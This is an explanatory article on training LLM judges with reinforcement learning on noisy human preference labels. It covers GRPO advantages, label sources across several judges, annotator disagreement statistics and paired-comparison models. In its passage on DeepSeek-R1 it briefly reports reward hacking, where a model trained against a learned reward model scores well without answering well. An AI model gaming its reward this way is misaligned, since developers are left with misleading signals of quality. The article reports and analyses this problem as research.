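# Treating noisy human preference labels as ground truth when training judges with reinforcement learning

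## How is a judge trained on human preferences by reinforcement learning?

A judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two candidate answers, reasons about them in writing, and picks the better one. Developers use judges to compare models, which would otherwise take paid people a lot of time. They also use a judge's verdicts as the reward for training a second model. That model learns to produce more of the kind of answer the judge picks, so a fault in the judge can spread to every model trained this way.

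A judge is trained on preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two answers. In the usual arrangement, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, a language model generates both answers and a human annotator picks one. The dataset stores that choice as a preference label, A or B. The label doesn't record how hard the choice was or how many other people would have made it.

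Training judges is a fairly recent use of human preference labels. The older use is training a scalar reward model, which gives each answer a single number. Its builders assume that the chance of an annotator preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two numbers. They then adjust the model until the answers annotators chose score above the ones they rejected. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this procedure. Training a chatbot to earn high scores from this model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

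A scalar model gives a number without reasons, and it cannot improve its score by thinking for longer. Researchers therefore turned to language models that reason in text before deciding. They first only prompted these models, then later trained them on examples of good judging. Such examples are scarce. Huang, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Think-J* that preference datasets typically contain labels but not the reasoning behind them. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a way to grade the final verdict, and the judge finds its own reasoning by trial and error. Several groups published such judges within a few months of each other in 2025. By September 2026, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) described reinforcement learning as the dominant approach in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*.

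### A method borrowed from mathematics

The grading method came from mathematics. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for RLHF with the reward model replaced by a program that checks answers. For a school mathematics problem, the program extracted the final number from the model's output and compared it with the reference answer. A match scored 10 and anything else scored 0. The training set had roughly 30,000 prompts, all mathematics problems or instructions with constraints that a program could test.

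Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) took the idea much further. Its first model, R1-Zero, learned from rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, with no worked solutions to imitate, and its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for these reasoning tasks because it had observed that long training against one leads to reward hacking, in which the model scores well without answering well. It still used a scalar reward model for general helpfulness, which no program can check, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage. So at the start of 2025 there was a fairly clear division between questions with checkable answers and questions of preference, which still relied on a learned reward model.

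Judge training crossed that border by changing the question. "Write a condolence note" has no answer to look up. "Which of these two condolence notes is better, A or B?" has only two possible answers, and the dataset already holds one of them. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, describe the step as converting prompts of both kinds into judgment tasks with verifiable rewards. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, argue that judging suits the method naturally, since a judge's output comes from a short list of possible outcomes. The reward that results fits on one line, here in the notation of Hong and colleagues:

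R = 1 if c = c\*, and 0 otherwise,

where c is the judge's verdict and c\* is the preference label, which they call "gold". This is the label-matching reward.

"Verifiable" means something different for preference labels than for mathematics. A program can check a judge's A-or-B verdict against a label as easily as it can check a number against a reference answer. But in mathematics the reference answer is also right, and anyone who doubts it can work the problem again. A preference label can't be checked this way because it only records that a particular annotator preferred one response. How much this matters depends on who or what supplied the label.

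### One training step

Most of these judges learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Earlier practice used a second network, about as large as the model being trained, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO replaces that network's estimate with the average reward over several attempts at the same question.

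A step begins with one preference pair. The judge reads it and writes a group of rollouts, each a separate piece of reasoning that ends in a verdict. The rollouts differ because the model samples its words at random. A program extracts each verdict, compares it with the label and assigns the reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every rollout:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

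Finally, the algorithm updates the judge, making the words in rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those in rollouts with negative advantages less likely. To keep the judge from changing too much at once, it caps the size of each change and penalizes drift from an earlier version of the model. Every word in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the reasoning becomes more or less likely along with the verdict that follows it.

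When every reward is 0 or 1, the advantage formula simplifies, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) both derive. Let q be the share of rollouts with reward 1. Each of those rollouts has an advantage of √((1−q)/q), and each rollout with reward 0 has an advantage of −√(q/(1−q)).

Suppose the judge writes eight rollouts, choosing A in five and B in three. If the label is A, then q is 5/8, the mean reward is 0.625, and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each A rollout has an advantage of about +0.77 and each B rollout about −1.29. If the label for the same rollouts is B instead, the three B rollouts receive the reward, the mean drops to 0.375, and the standard deviation stays the same. The advantages are then about −0.77 for A and +1.29 for B.

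Swapping the label reverses every push in any group, because each reward r becomes 1 − r, which flips the sign of every advantage without changing its size. The signs also reverse in implementations that scale the advantages differently. Code that uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger and which *SPPO* (2026) writes out, would give 0.72 and 1.21 in place of 0.77 and 1.29. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation and would give 0.375 and 0.625.

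The strength of the update depends on how often the judge already chooses each answer. If seven of eight rollouts choose A and the label is B, the one rollout that chose B has an advantage of about +2.65, while each of the others has about −0.38. A label the judge rarely predicts therefore strongly reinforces whatever reasoning led to it. If all eight rollouts choose A, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero whether the label is A or B.

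### Where the labels come from

Researchers implemented this scheme differently in four judges from 2025. Whitehouse and colleagues built J1 at Meta, Huang and colleagues built Think-J at Alibaba, and Xu and colleagues built J4R at Salesforce. At the National University of Singapore, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained JudgeLRM, which scores both answers from 1 to 10.

| Judge | Reward for the verdict | Other reward terms | Training pairs | What decided the label |
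|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1, Whitehouse and colleagues | 1 or 0 | None in the main recipe; a consistency reward in one variant | 22,000 | Construction: one answer made to be worse |
| JudgeLRM, Chen and colleagues | +2 if the scores rank the answers as the label does, −1.5 if not | Format (+1 to −1), closeness to the reference scores (up to 1), width of the gap (0.2) | 100,000 | GPT-4's scores |
| Think-J, Huang and colleagues | 1 or 0 | Format (0 or −0.5), strength of preference on a scale of 1 to 3 | About 9,800 for the largest model | Human annotators |
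| J4R, Xu and colleagues | 1 or 0 | Format (+0.5 or −0.5) | About 10,000 | Construction: one final answer right, one wrong |

Only Think-J learns from human choices, which come from the annotators of its two training sets, HelpSteer2-Preference and HH-RLHF. Huang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 707 hand-picked pairs. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for these pairs, and the researchers kept only its closing explanation. They then tried two kinds of reinforcement learning, one of them GRPO with the rewards in the table. For the strength term, the judge has to state how much better the preferred answer is. This term helped a 32-billion-parameter model a little and hurt an 8-billion-parameter one.

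At the other extreme, J4R trains a judge on labels that don't depend on human preferences. Xu and colleagues had three language models answer questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and ReClor, a set of multiple-choice questions on logical reading. They then paired answers that reached the correct result with answers that didn't, though a lucky guess still counts as correct. The judge's gains were specialised. Training an existing judge, CompassJudger-7B, on these pairs lowered its accuracy on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness from 83.3% to 77.8%, and on long answers to open-ended questions from 70.0% to 67.7%, but raised its accuracy on judging summaries by almost three points. A second version, which started from a general-purpose model with weaker judging skills, improved on all three.

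J1's training data includes 5,000 math pairs and 17,000 pairs built from prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For the WildChat pairs, Whitehouse and colleagues had a language model write a distorted version of the user's instruction and then answer that version. They labeled this answer the worse of the pair. It is reasonable to assume that a reply to the wrong question serves the user less well, but no user confirmed this, and a mild distortion might leave the two answers close in quality.

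One of J1's benchmarks has a part made of human choices and another made of answers that are objectively right or wrong. Training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 65.7% to 72.9% on right and wrong answers, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on human choices. This is consistent with the model learning more about correctness than taste from its training labels. However, noise in the human test labels could also hold down the score on human choices, and the 8-billion-parameter model gained about four points on each part.

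JudgeLRM is the case most easily mistaken for training on human preferences. Chen and colleagues state the aim as predicting scores that align with human judgments, but every training label came from GPT-4. Human labels appear only in PandaLM, a test set of about a thousand pairs. On that set, the 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with people 78.3% of the time, up from 64.0% before training, so GPT-4's labels evidently carried a good deal of information about human judgments. GPT-4 itself scored 66.5% on the same set in earlier work, perhaps with a different prompt. The reward also favors decisive scoring, because a judge that ranks the answers correctly earns an extra 0.2 if the gap between its scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's.

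Later work also draws its labels from a range of sources. Hong and colleagues train on HelpSteer3-Preference, which includes a short human-written reason with each label. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes its labels from a single strong model, designated the "gold-standard" judge. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a model labelled about 98,000 pairs in four Indian languages, and the developers acknowledge that they have not validated the resulting judge against human preferences. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses no annotators and collects its pairs from the natural behaviour of a community. "Trained on preferences" can therefore mean trained on people's choices, on another model's opinions, or on pairs with a planted flaw. Problems with human labels directly affect judges like Think-J. They affect JudgeLRM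 only through what GPT-4 learned from people, and they hardly affect J4R.

### Answer order and consistency rewards

Many judges change their verdict when the two answers trade places. This fault, called position bias, does not depend on who supplied the labels. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model behind J1 chose correctly 67.4% of the time with the answers in one order and 42.3% in the other. It was right in both orders on only 32.3% of pairs. Testers therefore often run each pair in both orders, as *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) does.

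To reduce the bias, Whitehouse and colleagues trained on both orders of every pair. In one variant they added a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. Compared with both-order training alone, this cut the share of reversed verdicts from 36.8% to 28.7% on the benchmark of right and wrong answers, and raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%. They also trained a judge that scores one answer at a time, so order cannot affect it, but it sometimes gives both answers the same score and so reaches no verdict.

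J4R corrects for order bias when it calculates the advantage. Xu and colleagues sample 32 rollouts per pair, 16 in each order, and add two advantages together, one measured against all 32 rollouts and one against the 16 in the same order. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first, 14 of 16 rollouts might be correct when the better answer comes first and only 4 of 16 when it comes second. A correct verdict then has a total advantage of about 1.26 in the first case and 2.61 in the second, so training reinforces correct verdicts more strongly in the order where the bias causes more errors. On JudgeBench, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 49.1% to 56.9%, compared with 52.0% for ordinary GRPO on data with the order balanced.

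Rewarding a judge for consistency when the two answers are swapped does not test whether the human label is correct, because the label moves with the answer it favours. If an annotator picked the worse answer by mistake, the judge earns the reward by picking that answer in both positions.

### Mistakes and differences of opinion

A label error is a preference label that its own annotator would withdraw on careful reflection. For example, an annotator comparing two answers about the dose of a medicine might miss that one gives milligrams instead of micrograms, and prefer that answer for its clear layout. They would withdraw the label if shown the mistake.

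Two annotators might disagree about the condolence notes, one preferring the short, restrained note and the other the warmer one, even after thinking it over for an afternoon. Neither label would be an error. The pair's preference split is the share of a stated population that would choose each answer, with p as the share for the first. If 60 people in 100 would choose the restrained note, p is 0.6 and the pair is contested. The number of contested pairs in a dataset has to be measured.

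Label-matching training treats the two cases identically. In the example of eight rollouts, a B label produces advantages of −0.77 and +1.29 whether the annotator misread a unit or belonged to a thoughtful minority of 40 in 100. But the two cases need different remedies. A second, more careful look can correct the medicine label, whereas a second annotator comparing the condolence notes would still have a 40% chance of choosing B, and more care would not reveal a "correct" label.

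Data cleaning seldom separates annotators' mistakes from real disagreement. Hong and colleagues remove pairs that annotators rated as ties, which excludes some close calls, but an annotator can hold a firm opinion that half the population rejects. They do separate objective tasks, where the deciding criterion is clear, from subjective ones, where the verdict depends on which criteria the judge applies and how it weighs them. Most real disagreement is presumably over subjective tasks, though annotators make mistakes on both.

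Huang and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF into four groups by "data quality", measured as the difference between a reward model's scores for the two answers. They then trained Think-J and a scalar-style classifier on each group. On the lower-quality groups, the classifier did worse than random guessing, while Think-J's performance stayed fairly steady. Evenly split opinion should leave a classifier near chance, so a result below chance suggests that many of those labels contradicted the test's answer key. The sorting doesn't show why, because a reward model fitted to pooled labels gives two answers similar scores whether annotators chose carelessly or chose carefully and split evenly.

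## How often do people disagree about which answer is better, and why?

To find out how contested a preference pair is, researchers show it to several people and compare their choices. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of comparisons on which two annotators pick the same answer. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

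κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each chose at random but picked each option as often as they really do. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for chance and also works when many annotators each judge only some of the pairs.

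Similar levels of raw agreement can give very different kappas, because the correction for chance depends on how often annotators use each option. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle personal information, annotators agreed on 78.1% of their preferences, for a kappa of 0.606. They agreed almost as often, 75.8% of the time, about whether an answer left out relevant information, but kappa was only 0.120. They marked 16.5% of answers as leaving something out, and two people marking answers at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), one annotator approved all 200 pairs in a quality check and the other approved 199, which gives raw agreement of 99.5% and a kappa of zero. When annotators use two options about equally, chance agreement is about 50%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed 56.0% of the time about which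 argument was more persuasive, and alpha was 0.118, very close to the 0.12 that the kappa formula gives with 50% chance agreement.

Allowing ties lowers raw agreement even when people don't have opposite preferences. Two people comparing research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave the same answer on 44.0% of comparisons and preferred opposite ideas on only 10%. In the remaining 46%, one chose a tie and the other had a preference.

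Many datasets use a graded scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and report a weighted kappa. The penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. This makes sense for grades, but the penalty is small when one annotator chooses "A is slightly better" and another chooses "B is slightly better". A label-matching reward keeps only which answer each annotator preferred, so when training a judge, those two ratings become opposite labels.

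### Agreement on the main datasets

Anthropic's 2022 dataset HH-RLHF is one of the two used to train the judge Think-J. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that it contains about 169,000 comparisons by 115 annotators. Only one annotator labeled each prompt, so we can't measure how often the annotators agreed with one another. Anthropic's researchers agreed with them 63% of the time, a figure cited in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). In Wu's own experiment, 50 people recruited online matched the recorded labels only 56.1% of the time.

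Agreement was higher in other early projects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports one in which researchers and annotators agreed on about 77% of comparisons. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs. They agreed on 77% once the researchers set ties aside, and reached opposite verdicts on 6.5%.

Later datasets collected several votes per pair. NVIDIA produced two of them, described in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). A third, MultiPref, has four votes on each of about 10,000 pairs, including two from people with a graduate degree in the subject.

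| Dataset | Annotators | Votes per pair | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 115 | 1 | None recorded | 63% raw, between annotators and researchers |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | About 1,000, all in the US | 3 to 5 | Possible, as equal scores | Weighted kappa 0.791 for helpfulness scores, after filtering |
| MultiPref (2024) | 189 or 227, by different counts | 4 | Allowed | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
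| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | More than 6,400, in 77 countries and regions | 3 to 5 | Not allowed | Weighted kappa 0.890, after filtering |

The two high kappas were measured after filtering. For HelpSteer2, agreement on helpfulness began at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the researchers clarified the guidelines, the vendor removed untrusted annotators, and only the three closest scores for each answer were kept. Dropping samples whose scores were still more than two points apart raised it to 0.791. In total, the vendor and the researchers discarded about half of the annotations. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the individual annotations, including samples missing from the public release. It compared which answer each annotator favored and by how much, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389.

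In HelpSteer3-Preference, filtering removes every pair whose three retained votes disagree about the winner from the data used to train reward models. Annotators voted from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3, with no zero. The researchers kept the three closest votes for each pair, deleted the pair if these were more than two points apart, then averaged them and rounded to a whole number. Three votes that disagree about the winner can pass the two-point limit only if each is −1 or +1. Their average then rounds to zero, which counts as a tie, and the researchers leave ties out of training. Because no annotator could vote for a tie, the ties that Hong and colleagues removed before training their judge on this dataset were split votes.

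Public arenas collect far more votes, but those votes don't show how often people agree. The French government runs one, which Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe in *compar:IA*. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. By February 2026 it had more than 250,000 votes, mostly on conversations in French. The unpaid voters judge answers to their own questions, so they know what they wanted, but no second person judges the same pair. Because voters don't need an account, researchers also can't reliably recognize returning voters to check whether they are consistent.

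### The causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if annotators favored different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

To find out why people disagree, the researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

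| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
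| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described such a server, and the other acted as one and waited for a command. People also disagreed about answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, because one model answered in 356 words and another in 53.

In Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy, more than 75% of disagreements involve things like length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. This establishes that most divided pairs give people a sensible reason to disagree, which is a little weaker than the researchers' conclusion that most disagreement comes from individual taste and not from annotators' errors. They inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and when one answer is long and the other short, a careless vote for the short one looks the same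 as a preference for brevity. Their "errors" class doesn't isolate label errors either, because it covers mistakes in the answers, and an annotator who notices such a mistake and forgives it, rather than overlooking it, hasn't made a label error.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models' scores reflect this disagreement. They trained scalar reward models from Llama 3 8B, some on majority labels and some on every individual vote. The models separated the two answers about as widely on divided pairs as on agreed ones. Even where most annotators had called a tie, a model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the answer it scored higher a 66% chance of winning, compared with 79% where annotators agreed on a winner. The researchers also compared divided pairs with agreed ones and measured how often the divided pair had the smaller reward gap. Random guessing would score 0.5.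 The model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, and training on every vote gave 0.438 and 0.489.

A language model prompted to act as a judge behaved similarly. Although it could declare a tie, it picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner slightly less often when people disagreed (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%). It also tended to favor certain kinds of answers. When people were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, it chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. On ambiguous prompts, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked the user to clarify.

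As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts a mean reward μ for each answer and a standard deviation σ for the spread of opinion about it. The difference between two answers' rewards then follows a bell curve with mean μA − μB and variance σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB, where the correlation ρ accounts for people reacting alike to similar answers. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training adjusts the model so that the area under the curve for each of these outcomes matches the share of annotators who voted for it.

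Suppose two answers have equal mean rewards. If the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% strong preferences, split evenly between the two answers. A scalar reward model would give the answers equal rewards in both cases, so it can't distinguish indifference from strong disagreement.

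The new model scored 0.615 at picking out pairs that divided annotators on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and predicted individual votes as accurately as before. A variant that predicts the distribution of annotators' scores reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, with slightly lower accuracy. These scores are better than chance but too low for either model to replace a second annotator. The researchers also used the variant to search WildBench, a benchmark scored by a language model, for prompts that divide people. In 21 of the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, one answer complied and the other refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying answer every time. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks.

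### Careless and unstable choices

People sometimes disagree with their own earlier choices, which differences in taste between people can't explain. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected about 1,000 judgments from people comparing answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They favored the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where the first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight. Ten people is a small sample, and some of the changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other answer.

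If each person has a usual choice and departs from it at random, at the same rate each time, then 68% self-agreement implies a departure rate of 20%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with the same tastes and the same departure rate would also agree only 68% of the time. The 63% agreement on HH-RLHF is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that people's tastes differ much. Not every departure is a label error, since someone who is almost indifferent may choose differently on different days and consider neither choice a mistake.

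Ratings can show larger swings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations rated by 1,500 people, and found 44 cases in which the same person had rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator rated a chatbot's routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, and 4 to apparent confusion or careless reading. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onward, which found that people readily answer questions they have no view on. They also acknowledge that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than answering such questions.

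People can be more consistent when the question is not about preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated them again after a long delay with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by a third of a point or less on average.

Annotators also show direct signs of inattention. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 first-round judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or odd behavior. In Wu's experiment, participants chose an answer and then explained why, but in 200 trials the page secretly showed them the answer they had rejected. They failed to notice in 91% of these trials. One participant praised the swapped answer as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer is a planet. Annotators who don't notice that an answer has changed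 are probably not checking its facts closely, though their original choices might still have been sound.

Fatigue is a frequent suspect, but there is less direct evidence for it. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, list it among the causes of noise and estimate the share of noisy labels in five datasets:

| Dataset | Who labeled it | Estimated noise |
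|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

These figures come from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, and not from people rechecking the labels. It can flag a pair that people disagree about as easily as one that was labeled by mistake. The estimate for HH-RLHF also covers 321,600 items, nearly twice the number of comparisons in the dataset. This suggests that the program was run on each answer separately, in which case a good answer that lost to a better one would look mislabeled. The high figures may largely reflect how hard it is to predict whether an answer was preferred without seeing the other one.

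### What a single label leaves out

A majority vote works well against careless mistakes. If each of three annotators independently makes a mistake 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. Voting works less well when people have different preferences. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a majority of three will choose A about 65% of the time and B about 35%, so a new panel could easily reverse the label.

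MultiPref's official labels are majority votes, so a three-to-one vote looks the same as a four-to-zero vote. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset, also ignores ties, which make up 26% of the annotations. Keeping every vote would help, but a few votes give only a rough estimate of how preferences split. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced a dataset with at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts. Even with ten votes on a pair, if about 60% of people prefer one answer, the estimate of that share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

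Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. Leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because those annotators tended to give lower harm ratings. The researchers take this as a sign that the noise is biased and won't average out. But part of the link between inconsistency and low ratings may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to the maximum of 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

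Think-J could not learn how divided people were from either of its training sets. HH-RLHF had only one vote per pair, and NVIDIA had removed outlying votes and pairs with large disagreements from HelpSteer2-Preference.

### Noise or information?

Wang, Dong and colleagues argue for removing disagreement because noisy labels confuse a model about what deserves a high score. Their results give some support. A reward model trained on about 10,000 HelpSteer2 pairs scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a standard test, while the same base model trained on the much larger HH-RLHF scored 73.9%. But HelpSteer2 also had answers from stronger models and detailed scores instead of simple choices, so filtering out disagreement can't explain the whole gap. On a separate group of older preference tests, some of them built from HH-RLHF, the HelpSteer2 model scored 66.5%, slightly below the HH-RLHF model's 68.8%.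 There is also a practical argument for removing disagreement, since a chatbot has to give some answer however people split, and its developers may reasonably want the one that most people prefer.

Those who treat disagreement as information reply that the filters don't only remove mistakes. Wang, Zeng and colleagues deleted pairs with large disagreements because they took these as signs that a task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. Only the second is an error. A split over an ambiguous prompt could teach a model to ask what the user meant, and a split over length could show that readers want different amounts of detail. Deleting such pairs loses this information. Deletion may not always help with noisy labels either, since the 2023 survey cites an early project in which leaving out low-confidence labels generally did not improve the reward model.

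Ghafouri and colleagues object to both positions because each assumes that a vote expresses a preference. They would discard votes with no opinion behind them, rewrite questions that people misread, and keep disagreement only where each person's view is stable. Sorting votes this way requires asking people the same question twice, and widely used preference datasets rarely include such repeats. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes repeating questions to monitor annotators and set their pay. Asking several people about the same pairs twice would also help considerably to show how much disagreement is noise. If annotators agreed with themselves 95% of the time and with each other 70%, most of the disagreement would be real difference of opinion, whereas if both figures were 70%, most of it would be noise.

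## What can pairwise choices reveal about preferences?

Psychologists learned to measure preferences from inconsistent choices long before anyone trained a language model on them. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, described how to place things like handwriting samples or children's drawings on a numerical scale by asking which of two is better. A person who sees the same pair many times doesn't always choose the same one. Thurstone inferred that the impression an item makes varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value, which is the item's position on the scale. On each occasion, the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression. The law that follows is:

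S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two items, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the impressions, and r is the correlation between the impressions. x₁₂ is calculated from the choices by converting the share for item 1 into standard deviations of a bell curve. In Case V, the simplest version, every item has the same spread and the impressions are uncorrelated, so the distance is √2 × x₁₂ spreads. If people choose the first answer 76% of the time, the two answers are about one spread apart. At 60% the distance is 0.36, and at 50% it is zero. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues built to predict divided opinion uses the same expression for variance.

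Thurstone derived the law for one person making many choices. Applying it to a group in which each person chooses once means assuming that impressions across the group also follow a bell curve. Thurstone thought this safe "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Preference datasets pool choices from many people in this way.

### The Bradley-Terry model

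In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model with simpler arithmetic. Each item has a positive strength w, and the chance that item 1 beats item 2 is

P(1 beats 2) = w₁ ÷ (w₁ + w₂).

If u is the logarithm of w, this equals 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₂)), which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scalar reward models usually rest on this formula. Ernst Zermelo had introduced it in 1929, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. The formula gives very similar results to Thurstone's Case V in practice, according to Bradley (1982) in *Paired Comparisons*.

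Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of one product. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. The fitted strengths of the four versions are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, so the model's estimate of the chance that version 2 beats version 1 is 0.519 ÷ (0.108 + 0.519), or 83%. The estimate differs slightly from 80% because the model also uses the results of both versions against the other two. Nobody compared version 3 with version 4, but the model predicts that version 3 would win 62% of the time.

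Both models assume that some choices will be inconsistent and use them to estimate the distance between options. If tasters had always chosen versions 2 and 3 over versions 1 and 4, the data would show which versions were better but not by how much. The fitted strengths of versions 1 and 4 would fall to zero, making their distance from versions 2 and 3 infinite.

A label-matching reward is the same whether 51% or 95% of people would have chosen the labeled answer, and the judge's verdict cannot express the difference. A scalar reward model can express it as a gap between two scores, although Zhang and colleagues found that these gaps hardly reflected how divided annotators were.

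### Testing whether one scale fits

Case V and the Bradley-Terry model both imply strong stochastic transitivity. If people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, the rate at which they choose A over C must be at least as high as both of those rates. Bradley's tasters met this condition, choosing version 2 over 3 in 73% of comparisons, 3 over 1 in 72%, and 2 over 1 in 80%.

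The Bradley-Terry model is stricter, because it requires the odds to multiply. Odds of 2.7 to 1 and 2.6 to 1 imply odds of 7 to 1, or 88%. The observed 80% is lower, but in Bradley's test the mismatches over the whole table were no larger than chance would often produce. The model has little freedom to fit such a table. Fang and colleagues point out that the choice rates among n items have n(n−1)/2 free values, while the model has only n−1. With four items, the model has three free values to fit six choice rates.

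Thurstone's full law can violate strong stochastic transitivity, because an item with an unusually wide spread has choice rates closer to 50%. The law still implies weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that if people choose A over B and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time.

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced a test in 1940 that needs only one choice per pair. They counted circular triads, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply the method to language models. If item i wins sᵢ of its comparisons in a set of n items, the number of circular triads is

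T = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ−1)/2.

The first term counts every set of three items, and the second counts the sets in which one item beats both of the others. Suppose an annotator compares all ten pairs of five answers. One answer wins four times, three answers win twice each, and the last never wins. Of the ten sets of three, 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9 have an outright winner, so one triad is circular and T = 1. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of T to its largest possible value, which is 5 for five answers, so here it is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

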